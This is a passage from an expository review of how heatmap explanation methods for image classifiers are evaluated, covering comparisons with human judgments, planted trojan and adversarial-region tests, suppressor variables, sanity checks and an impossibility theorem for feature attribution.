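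Cutting out the object also makes it easier to recognize. An elephant partly hidden among trees is hard to spot in a tenth of a second, but easy once the trees are removed. Consistency would then fall even if people relied only on the elephant in both versions. The comparison shows that a region can be sufficient for people without reproducing how they perform on the whole picture, but it is weaker evidence about which pixels they use when they see the whole picture.

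### Twelve explanation methods on eleven networks

Bubbles required 36,000 trials for 40 photographs, making it impractical on a larger scale, so Muzellec and colleagues asked whether heatmaps from networks could replace it. They applied 12 explanation methods to 11 networks, from the older AlexNet to vision transformers. Three were perturbation methods: occlusion, feature ablation (which switches features off) and feature permutation (which shuffles their values).

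Different methods gave very different heatmaps for the same network, while heatmaps from one method varied far less across repeated versions of a network. That variation may have been small because of the paper's training procedure, which changes only a network's last layer and may have made the repeated versions almost identical.

The researchers then checked whether responses to masked pictures reveal how similar two networks' heatmaps are:

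1. For each network, find the other network whose accuracy across photographs is most similar to it. Call the first the target and the second the reference.
2. Make heatmaps A_T and A_R for both, and measure their similarity as 1/‖A_R − A_T‖₂, averaged over photographs.
3. Keep only the highest-ranked pixels in the reference's heatmap and paint the rest grey.
4. Run both networks on these pictures and correlate their accuracies across photographs.

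If the test works, methods that give more similar heatmaps in step 2 should also give higher correlations in step 4. With a ResNet-50 as the target, the method rankings from the two steps had a correlation of 0.70. But the researchers tried 12 mask sizes, from 1% to 50% of the pixels, and reported the size with the best agreement for each network. This makes the test look more reliable than it would with a size chosen in advance.

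Step 4 also ranks the methods by average correlation. Noise Tunnel Saliency, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, came first with 0.73. Deconvolution, an older method that passes signals backwards through the network, came last with 0.66. All three perturbation methods were in the lower half, with occlusion eighth, feature permutation ninth and feature ablation tenth.

This ranking is weak evidence against them. Its scores differ by at most 0.07, and they measure how similarly two networks respond to the same masked pictures, not how well the heatmaps match human judgments.

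### What the tests on people found

For the tests on people, Muzellec and colleagues used ConvNeXt, the network whose accuracy across photographs was most like people's. They showed 56 people masked versions of the 40 photographs, which had not been used to choose the network or the methods. The masks came only from the best and worst methods in the ranking, so the study did not test occlusion or any other perturbation method on people.

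With masks from Noise Tunnel Saliency, people were right at least 84% of the time, even when they saw only 5% of the pixels. They were more accurate than with Bubbles at all six mask sizes. Consistency was also higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test). With Deconvolution, accuracy and consistency fell faster as the masks kept fewer pixels.

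The 84% is not directly comparable with the 19.2% that Carter and colleagues found when people saw 5% of the pixels, because their participants chose among ten classes instead of two and saw much smaller pictures.

Muzellec and colleagues then used ConvNeXt's accuracy on the masked photographs, instead of people's, to predict people's accuracy on the originals. They found no significant difference from Bubbles (p = 0.684) and conclude that their method can replace Bubbles without new human trials. However, a test on six mask sizes could easily miss a real difference, so this is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

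The statistics reported for the best method's advantage over the worst in this comparison are also inconsistent. The paper gives a t value of 1.888 with five degrees of freedom and a p value of 0.009. That t value corresponds to a p value of about 0.06 in a one-sided test and 0.12 in a two-sided one, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

The same difference between the two methods appeared in monkeys. Two macaques did the same task, and a self-supervised ResNet-50 best matched their performance. The network's accuracy on masked photographs predicted the monkeys' accuracy on the originals better when the masks came from Noise Tunnel Saliency than when they came from Deconvolution. With Noise Tunnel Saliency masks, the network's internal activity also better predicted the responses of neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects.

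People can choose between two objects when they see only the pixels with large average gradients in ConvNeXt, and the photographs that are hard to recognize from these pixels tend to be hard to recognize in full. Muzellec and colleagues describe the best heatmaps as recovering human visual strategies. A narrower reading seems safer, because people may still use other pixels when they can see the whole picture.

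### Accuracy and agreement with ClickMe maps

The more accurate of the 11 networks also behaved more like people, with a correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and consistency with people. The correlation was 0.74 in a much larger set of networks tested on ImageNet.

Fel and colleagues found a different trend when they compared heatmaps in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022). As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their heatmaps agreed less with the regions people had marked in ClickMe. Their score is

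agreement = (rank correlation between network and human maps) / (agreement among people),

so a score of 1 means that a network's maps match people's as well as people match one another.

These findings are compatible because they come from measures of different things. Two systems can have difficulty with the same photographs, perhaps because the object is small or partly hidden, while relying on different parts of the object. The networks also differed. Muzellec and colleagues tested 11, from AlexNet to much newer designs, and agreement on difficult photographs could improve over that range even if the heatmaps became less human-like.

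The trade-off does not seem to be inevitable. Fel and colleagues trained networks to imitate human maps as well as to classify correctly. In general form, such training minimises

L_class + λ · L_map,

where L_class measures classification errors, L_map measures the difference between the network's heatmap and the human one, and λ sets the balance. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that these networks adopted human strategies and also became more accurate. The thesis finds a link between robustness and human-like explanations too. It studies 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the size of the change to the input.

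More recent work suggests that the training objective matters even when the network's design stays the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of one network to maximise, after rescaling the two terms,

(1 − α) · log p(y|x) + α · log p(x).

The first term rewards the network for giving image x its correct label y. The second rewards it for learning what images look like in general. Ordinary classifiers use only the first term, so α is 0.

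Agreement with ClickMe was highest at α = 0.3 and lower at both extremes, but α = 0.8 was best for reproducing how people disagree about ambiguous pictures. The networks had a fairly old design and worked on compressed images, so the study does not show whether today's largest classifiers agree with people more or less than these networks did.

These ClickMe scores also come from gradient maps, not from covering parts of the image. Gradients measure how a network's output responds to tiny changes in its input, and Menn and colleagues argued that training can make them cleaner without changing which features the network uses. Chang Ortega and colleagues also needed a second network to translate the gradients from the compressed image back into pixels, which may have affected the maps. The trade-off and the gains from training may therefore not hold for occlusion, LIME or RISE.

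### Does a better-looking heatmap mean a better classifier?

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested what happens when training pushes heatmaps towards the object. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They added one of three shortcuts that often revealed the answer: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. Because they built the pictures themselves, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment.

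Researchers compared two approaches. The first changed the heatmaps, either by penalising relevance outside the garment or by rewarding a match with its outline. The second changed the training pictures, and its most successful version, called Sufficiency, added pictures that showed only the garment.

| Type of training | Largest average gain in relevance on the object | Largest average gain in accuracy |
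|---|---|---|
| Changing the heatmaps | 14 points | 1.6 points |
| Changing the training pictures | Smaller | 4.8 points |

The accuracy figures matter most on test pictures where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, because a network that still relies on it will then make mistakes. The researchers also measured reliance more directly with

Φ = (accuracy on the garment alone) − (accuracy on the shortcut alone).

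Sufficiency increased Φ most reliably when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly predictive background. It worked less well with the tint, which also covered the garment. Training on the heatmaps sometimes increased Φ, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent. A heatmap can therefore become much more plausible while the classifier still uses a shortcut.

Plausibility improved most for gradient maps, which the training acted on, and for closely related methods. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP heatmaps of the same networks improved less, and less consistently. This is a good reason to check a network trained towards human maps with a method that wasn't used in its training, although an unchanged occlusion map would not prove that the network's reasoning had stayed the same.

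Dembinsky and colleagues also tested faithfulness by replacing pixels in order of relevance. More plausible heatmaps were not reliably more faithful, and neither were heatmaps of networks that had learned to rely more on the garment. When the background was strongly predictive, Sufficiency improved both accuracy and reliance on the garment in a ResNet18, but all six explanation methods became less faithful. A heatmap that marks a shortcut can be very faithful if the network uses that shortcut, and some of this faithfulness may be lost when the network starts to combine several kinds of evidence.

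The study used small, artificial pictures and did not use ClickMe maps or Fel and colleagues' exact training method. Human maps may also be more useful for training than plain outlines, because they distinguish between parts of an object. But the results show that agreement with human maps cannot replace a test of what the classifier uses, especially when the classifier has been trained to maximise that agreement.

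### Predicting human ratings

Researchers can ask people to rate explanations instead of comparing maps. In the study by Müller and colleagues, 32 participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each region depicted its class. Their average ratings largely matched the results of the classification task, so ratings can give a fair idea of which regions people will be able to recognise. For objects, drawn regions scored 9.7, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For indoor scenes, XRAI scored only 4.5 and Grad-CAM 7.2.

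*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, introduces PASTA, a 2026 benchmark designed to predict human ratings of explanations automatically. The researchers collected about 633,000 ratings of 20 explanation methods on 1,000 images. The questions included whether an explanation matched how the rater would explain the class, whether it was trustworthy and whether it was easy to understand. In two other questions, raters judged how much the explanation changed when the image was altered.

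Raters generally preferred heatmaps to explanations that list concepts, such as "fur" or "wheels". The paper reports that they also tended to prefer perturbation methods, naming LIME and SHAP. But it also reports that EigenCAM and Deep Feature Factorization, which simplify a network's internal activity, gave more consistent and preferred explanations, so it is hard to tell whether people like perturbation heatmaps best.

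PASTA predicts a rating by laying the heatmap over the photograph and passing the result to a large pretrained model that turns pictures into lists of numbers. A smaller network then estimates the rating from these numbers and the class label. The training data excluded the images and explanation methods used for testing. Predictions were best for the first two questions, which were about agreement with the rater's own explanation and about trust. Raters also agreed more with one another on these two questions.

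All the ratings came from 24 people, who each gave more than 26,000 on average. The researchers trained and monitored the raters with help from a psychologist, which probably made the ratings more consistent. Other groups, such as radiologists looking at heatmaps of scans, may have different preferences.

PASTA scores a heatmap without querying the classifier that the heatmap is supposed to explain. If two classifiers gave an image the same label for different reasons, the same heatmap would get the same score for both, even if it correctly explained only one. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest combining the score with measures of faithfulness, but they also use it alone to select, for each image, the explanation that people would probably find closest to their own. If a classifier recognised a horse by a copyright tag in the image, this procedure would tend to discard the heatmap that showed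 the tag and keep one that showed the horse.

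## Tests where the classifier's real features are known

If a heatmap for "horse" marks the fence and people mark the head, the heatmap may be wrong, or the classifier may be relying on the fence. Comparing the heatmap with people's choices can't show which, because an ordinary photograph comes with no independent record of what the classifier used. Researchers therefore choose in advance what the classifier will respond to, either by altering a picture so that one region changes the decision or by training a classifier to react to a chosen feature, such as a sticker. A faithful heatmap should then mark that region or feature, even if people wouldn't consider it relevant.

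### Attacking one region

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, tested Inception v3 on 112 photographs they had taken themselves, so the network could not have trained on them. They divided each photograph into segments by colour and confined an adversarial perturbation to one segment at a time, always aiming for the class "wolf spider". In one picture, faint noise on a single blossom changed the network's answer from "flower" to "wolf spider". A person still sees only flowers, so a heatmap that looks plausible to a person would not help here.

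The attacks produced 608 altered pictures. The researchers explained each one with LIME and two gradient methods, then compared the marked pixels P with the attacked region C:

J = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|.

They did this for LIME's top segment, its top two, and so on up to its top 20, and each time gave the gradient methods the same number of pixels. Among the three methods, LIME had an average rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the plain gradient 2.58. All three did clearly better than a random choice of pixels.

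The plain gradient came last even though the attack itself follows the gradient, probably in part because the attacked regions were compact and LIME marks compact segments. Suppose the attack covers 2,500 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. LIME marks a segment of the same size, with 1,750 pixels inside the region, and scores 0.54. A gradient map puts 1,000 of its top 2,500 pixels inside the region, scatters the rest over the picture and scores 0.25. But anyone looking at the gradient map would still see where the attack was, because it marks 40% of the attacked region and only about 3% of everything else.

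### Spreading the change over the whole picture

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, tried to remove this advantage. They let the attack alter the entire photograph, and they averaged the gradient maps within segments so that every method ranked the same units. With changes everywhere, no single region is the right answer, so they tested the explanations differently:

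1. Alter an ImageNet photograph until the network chooses a new class.
2. Explain the new decision and take the three highest-ranked segments.
3. Copy the changes in those three segments into the original photograph.
4. Check whether the decision changes.

The table shows how often it did, using segments that follow the colours of the image.

| Network | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
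|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 60.2% | 57.8% | 52.2% |
| VGG16 | 55.4% | 49.4% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8% | 19.4% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 28.1% |

LIME still did best, so its earlier success did not come entirely from the compact attacks. But its lead depended on how the image was divided into segments. With a grid of 16 squares, LIME and guided backpropagation were almost level on ResNet-50, at 17.5% and 17.6%. All the rates were lower with squares, partly because three squares out of 16 carry less of the change than three segments out of about 11. When the researchers copied equal shares of the segments, LIME did better with colour-based segments and the gradient methods did better with squares.

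Whether 40% is a poor result is hard to judge, because some perturbations may need more than three segments to work. Hoedt and colleagues therefore compared the explanations with a simple rule that picks the segments where the picture changed most. On photographs, every method at least matched this rule, though on DenseNet161 only LIME beat it. On audio recordings, where a network had to detect singing, LIME did worse than the rule. Because 11 segments form only 165 sets of three, the researchers could have made a stronger comparison on the photographs by trying every set to see how often at least one worked.

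In a more direct test, Hoedt and colleagues kept the change in only one segment, used only pictures where that was enough to alter the decision, and checked whether each method ranked that segment first. LIME used the same segments, so mismatched borders could not explain a failure. On Inception v3, every method missed the altered segment more often than it found it. They conclude that explanation methods have trouble finding the parts of an input that are really relevant.

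This conclusion may be too harsh, because the region that changed the decision may not be the one that contributes most to it. Suppose segment A adds 5 points to "wolf spider" both before and after the attack, while segment B adds 0 before and 3 after. The score for "flower" stays at 6. The attack on B raises "wolf spider" from 5 to 8 and changes the decision from "flower" to "wolf spider", but A still contributes more than B. An accurate heatmap of the altered picture would rank A first, and the test would count this as a miss. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that pixels outside the attacked region can still contribute to both labels.

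Rao (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, changes the classifier so that some parts of the input cannot affect a given output. The test places several images in a grid and gives each its own classification head, the last part of the network, which receives nothing from the other images. If an explanation of one head's output assigns relevance to the other images, that must be an error. The test doesn't establish which pixels matter within the image that the head receives.

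### Planting a trigger in the classifier

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a network, so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, trained several trojans into a ResNet50. One made it classify any photograph with a small smiley face as "bullfrog", and another made it classify a wallet with a green star as "orangutan".

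The researchers planted the triggers by training the network further on ImageNet photographs, adding a 64 by 64 patch to one in 3,000. They blurred the edges of the patches and varied their colours so that the network would not learn to react just to a sharp border. The patches then worked on at least 85% of the intended photographs, and the network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

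The researchers used 16 methods to make heatmaps of 100 photographs with patches. Six of the methods were perturbation methods, including occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The correct map g is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, a heatmap a has values from −1 to 1, and the error is the average of |a − g| over all pixels. Most methods had lower error than an edge detector, which does not use the network. But most also had higher error, almost every time, than a blank map of zeros. Only occlusion frequently had lower error than the blank map.

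This result is less damning than it sounds, because the measure favors blank maps. The patch covers about 8% of the picture, so a blank map's error is only 0.082. A heatmap that gives the patch a perfect 1 and everything else a faint 0.1 has a higher error, 0.092, even though it shows the patch clearly. Casper and colleagues caution that a map can be informative without covering the whole trigger and nothing else. They add that the blank map is still a weak baseline, because a map that marked a single pixel under the trigger and left the rest blank would beat it.

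A later version of the paper added a second network, VGG19, and replaced the error with the correlation between the heatmap and the correct map, which would give the faint-background example a perfect score. Occlusion was now the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, though LIME, Shapley value sampling and a few others did somewhat better than the detector on average. Occlusion therefore kept its lead under a fairer measure, but the blank-map result seems to depend heavily on how the researchers scored the maps.

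The test also suits occlusion because the trigger is compact and appears once, so covering it should usually switch the behaviour off. By contrast, in the earlier example of a horse whose head and legs were each sufficient, occlusion gave both a relevance of zero. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly on small features, large features and sets of features. Even in their own test, the correct map is debatable for some triggers. The green star works only on wallets, so the network's output depends on the wallet too, but the test counts any relevance on the wallet as an error.

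### A feature can matter without being informative

When features are planted, it is unclear whether a heatmap is wrong to mark a suppressor variable, such as the lighting. The classifier's output can depend on such a variable even though it carries no information about the label by itself.

Suppose a scan has two regions. The first has brightness x₁ = y + s, where y is +1 for disease and −1 for health, and s is a disturbance from the scanner. The second region shows only the disturbance, so x₂ = s. Both are measured from their average, 0. The classifier computes

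f = x₁ − x₂ = y,

and is always right.

A patient with the disease and a disturbance of 2 has x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and f = 1. Replacing the first region with its average lowers the score by 3, and replacing the second raises it by 2. Occlusion therefore gives the two regions relevances of 3 and −2, and Shapley values are the same because the classifier is linear. The smallest l2 change that reaches the decision boundary lowers x₁ by 0.5 and raises x₂ by 0.5, so a dense counterfactual marks both regions equally.

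*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the same behaviour in simulations, where LIME, SHAP and several other methods did not identify suppressors as unimportant. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for a linear problem with two variables and shows that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all give the suppressor some importance when the features are correlated. Pixel flipping, which belongs to the same family as the deletion test, does too. A method that ignored suppressors could therefore score worse on a common test of faithfulness.

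In this example, marking the second region correctly shows what the output depends on, but it would mislead a reader looking for signs of disease. Researchers who run a planted-feature test have to state which of the two they are checking. It is also unclear how much suppressors matter in real photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

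### Does relevance follow whatever stands out?

A heatmap might also mark a feature simply because it is bright or has sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the collection:

- **Confounded**: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
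- **Balanced**: half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label.
- **No watermark**: the photographs were unaltered.

The table shows the chance, in per cent, that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat.

| Training photographs | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
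| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks had clearly learned the shortcut, because they did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the label. If heatmaps reveal shortcuts, the confounded networks' heatmaps should have given the watermark far more relevance than the balanced networks' heatmaps did.

They gave the watermark only slightly more relevance. In all three groups, the watermark's pixels had roughly twice the picture's average relevance, and the same pixels had about average relevance when the watermark was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced photographs explained 2% to 3%. An edge filter, which doesn't use a network, also gave the watermark extra relevance.

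The five methods were Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). None of them covers regions of the image, as occlusion and LIME do. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used LRP to find the copyright tag in the horse images. The new result weakens their heatmap evidence, since LRP might have marked the tag even if the classifier had not relied on it. It does not affect their other evidence, which came from cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car.

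Perturbation methods may share some of the problem. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between each pixel and a replacement value, usually zero, so bright pixels tend to get more relevance. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding, so that 0 meant light and 1 meant dark, the pictures looked exactly the same, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less relevance than the same area without a watermark. Covering regions with black could produce a similar bias, as it did with the dark bird on the snow.

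The networks may also have played a larger part than the percentages suggest. A balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the fur underneath, and a faithful heatmap should then mark it. The researchers discarded the sign of every relevance score, so a watermark that always pushed a network towards "dog" could look the same as one that pushed it in both directions. Covering the watermark and rerunning the networks would probably separate the groups better, but the study did not try this.

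### Can people use a correct heatmap?

Even a heatmap that marks the right region may not help people understand the classifier. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured how much heatmaps help by asking 1,150 people to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps, so a heatmap could help only by teaching them something general about the classifier.

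In one task, the researchers deliberately trained the classifier on biased photographs so that it told huskies from wolves by the background. Another task used two families of leaves that are hard for a non-expert to tell apart. The last used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, and half of the classifier's answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's answers in the final session.

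| Task | No heatmap | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.9% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Across all three sessions, occlusion helped significantly with the huskies and wolves but not with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Another group in the husky task saw maps of what stands out visually, made without the classifier, and scored 61.4%. This suggests that people learned something from the occlusion heatmaps that they could not have learned from visual salience alone.

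Scores on the deletion test did not predict which methods helped people. If anything, methods with better scores helped slightly less. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when people need to know what the classifier responds to as well as where. A heatmap can mark a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, colour or size matters. In support of this, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they marked looked alike in both classes. The idea is plausible, but with only three tasks, something else about the foxes could explain why heatmaps failed there.

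Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly varied the correctness of the explanation. They used artificial curves instead of photographs so that their 200 participants could not rely on what they knew about animals. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random bumps of similar size. The researchers drew the heatmaps themselves, without a real classifier or explanation method, and shifted them to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive part.

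Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more. Unlike in the fox study, they could see the heatmaps during the test. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the decisive part | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The fall from 100% to 70% was clear, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Below 70%, further errors made little difference, since people were already close to guessing. These percentages do not translate into scores on the tests described above, so we cannot use them to determine how accurate an occlusion or LIME heatmap has to be.

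With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. People were also poor judges of their own success. With the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group had done barely better than guessing.

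## What no perturbation method can establish

Researchers who plant a trigger or a watermark know in advance what the classifier should respond to. For most classifiers, they have only the classifier's outputs and the heatmaps they can compute from those outputs. A two-pixel example shows how much this evidence leaves undetermined.

### Two pixels and four classifiers

Suppose a picture has two pixels, each either 0 or 1. One shows the object and the other shows a watermark. In every real picture the two are equal, so the watermark appears exactly when the object does. Four classifiers score the picture (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the object pixel:

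- **Object only** returns x₁.
- **OR** returns 1 if at least one pixel is 1.
- **AND** returns 1 only if both pixels are 1.
- **Average** returns (x₁ + x₂)/2.

All four score 1 on (1, 1) and 0 on (0, 0), so no test on real pictures can tell them apart. They differ only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which a perturbation method creates by covering one pixel with 0. The table shows the explanations for the picture (1, 1), with the object pixel first. A set counts as sufficient if it keeps the score at 1.

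| Classifier | Occlusion | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Object |
| OR | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | Object; watermark |
| AND | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Both together |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Both together |

The Shapley values are the same for OR, AND and the average. In OR, the first pixel to appear raises the score from 0 to 1, and in AND, the last one does. Each pixel gets the credit in one of the two orders, so its value is 0.5. Someone who sees only these values can't tell whether covering the watermark would leave the score at 1, halve it or reduce it to 0.

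Occlusion distinguishes the four classifiers from one another, but its result for OR is the same as for a classifier that ignores the picture and always returns 1. The sufficient sets distinguish OR from AND, but not AND from the average. If a score of 0.5 counted as sufficient, the average would have the same two sufficient sets as OR. Real photographs also often have several sufficient sets.

People would name the object pixel in every case. Only the explanations of the object-only classifier agree with them.

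A more realistic replacement value would make the explanations worse. Because the two pixels are always equal, a perfect image generator would restore the covered pixel from the visible one. Occlusion would then return (0, 0) for all four classifiers. Shapley values would assign equal credit to both pixels, even for the classifier that never uses the watermark, just as they assigned credit to body mass index in the mortality model that left it out. The four classifiers differ only on pictures that never occur, so only a method that uses out-of-distribution inputs can distinguish them.

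### From the classifier to people

The example suggests a general argument with three premises:

1. If a method is faithful, its explanation depends only on the classifier, the picture and the chosen perturbation.
2. Classifiers that agree on all natural images can use different features.
3. Which features people consider relevant is a fact about people, so it stays the same when someone swaps the classifier.

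If a method always highlighted exactly the features people consider relevant, its explanation of a given picture would be the same for every classifier and so would contain no information about the classifier. A faithful method can therefore recover the human features only when the classifier uses them.

Perturbation explanations may still often pick out the features humans consider relevant, but this agreement isn't guaranteed. High accuracy on natural images doesn't guarantee it either, because an accurate classifier may use different features from the ones humans consider relevant.

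### Does the heatmap depend on the classifier?

The first premise is close to a definition of faithfulness, but some popular methods violate it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. One replaces a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

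Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant of Grad-CAM that uses it failed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the class, but the outline of a bird remained visible even after several more layers were randomised. This is because multiplying by pixel values copies some of the photograph into the heatmap.

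Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector produces pictures much like some of these heatmaps. People may take the highlighted edges as an explanation because they already expect the object to matter.

None of these tests covered occlusion, LIME or RISE. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) argues that such methods pass in principle, because they rely only on the classifier's scores and a ruined classifier gives wrong scores. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) checked this in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, using networks that play four Atari games. They randomised the networks' layers and compared heatmaps from five perturbation methods on 1,000 states per game.

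Using only the classifier's scores allows a heatmap to change with the classifier, but much of what a person sees in it may still come from the picture. LIME's heatmaps kept very similar edges and shapes after randomisation, probably because LIME finds its segments in the picture without running the network. A method that blurs small circles depended only weakly on the output layer until the researchers modified it.

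Passing these checks also doesn't show that a method works well. Huber and colleagues say the checks identify methods that don't work at all, but don't measure how well the others work. Shapley values would pass in the two-pixel example because most changes to the classifier change them, but they can't distinguish OR from AND.

### Same answers, different features

The two-pixel example proves the second premise for an artificial world. Whether the premise holds for real photographs depends on how strictly one reads "all natural images". Watermarks and horses sometimes appear separately, so a large enough collection would include pictures on which the four classifiers disagree. Under the strict reading, the premise is more plausible for features that nearly always occur together, such as a zebra's stripes and its outline.

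A weaker version is enough for most purposes, because people only test a classifier on a limited collection of images. *DECAF* (You, 2026) deliberately created such a case with simple computer-generated scenes. The classifiers were first trained to recognise an object's shape, so the colour of the floor had little effect on their output for complete pictures. Extra training on partly revealed pictures then made some classifiers react strongly to the floor and others ignore it. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this difference, but it would affect a perturbation method's results as soon as the method hid part of the scene.

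### Can a model of human judgments show what people use?

Explaining a model that predicts people's judgments could avoid the need for the third premise. If the model predicts those judgments well, its heatmaps may also show what people rely on.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested this on 1,367 AI-generated images. Twenty-five people had rated how authentic each image looked. The researchers left six pretrained networks unchanged and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating, repeating the training ten times per architecture.

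The best models' predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.63. Disagreement among the raters would limit even a perfect model to about 0.82, so these models reached nearly 80% of the possible score. The researchers then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a form of occlusion that covers squares of three sizes around every pixel.

Retraining the same architecture gave similar heatmaps, with average correlations from 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Across architectures, agreement was low for LIME and close to zero for occlusion, except that the occlusion maps of two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19, had a correlation of 0.35.

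People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated, at 0.84. Once the researchers statistically removed the effect of quality, the two VGG networks' predictions had almost no relationship with authenticity, while the other four networks' predictions kept a modest one, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.24. A model can therefore predict a human judgment fairly well by tracking something correlated with it, like the watermark in the two-pixel example.

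Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that explanations of such models are weak evidence about how people think. The term "non-identifiable" in their title means that the same behaviour fits several explanations, so the behaviour cannot determine which is right.

Their data support the practical warning better than the strict claim. The models didn't behave identically, and a correlation of 0.63 allows for substantial differences between them. Some of the disagreement may also come from the methods, since LIME's linear fit captured only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the models' responses, depending on the architecture. The similarity within an architecture is partly due to all ten versions sharing the same pretrained network. The study also has no independent map of what the raters used, so it can't show whether any of the architectures used the same features.

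### An impossibility theorem

The argument so far allows that a method might at least discover what the classifier does. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that users of some methods cannot count even on that. Let φ_j be the relevance of feature j, and let μ be the distribution from which the method draws its replacement values, X. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

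- **Complete**: Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], so the relevances add up to the difference between the picture's score and the average score on replacements.
- **Linear**: if f is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then φ_j is what the method would give feature j if f_j were the whole classifier.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The user wants to know how the score behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value while the other features stay fixed. Some of the replacement values must lie outside this range, and the family of possible classifiers must include ones that behave in either of the ways under consideration inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

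The user then has to choose between two possible behaviours, A and B, from the heatmap alone. Let Spec be the chance of correctly answering A, and Sens the chance of correctly answering B, each for the least favourable classifier with that behaviour. The theorem states that

Spec + Sens ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the heatmap guarantees nothing better than guessing.

This covers two common tasks. In recourse, the user asks whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the score. In spurious feature detection, the user asks whether the score responds to a feature at all, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

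The proof constructs classifiers that respond differently to small changes in the picture but receive the same relevance. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5, the replacement value is a dark grey of 0.2, and the user asks about changes of up to 0.1. Three classifiers that depend only on this pixel could score it as follows, with scores changing linearly between the values shown.

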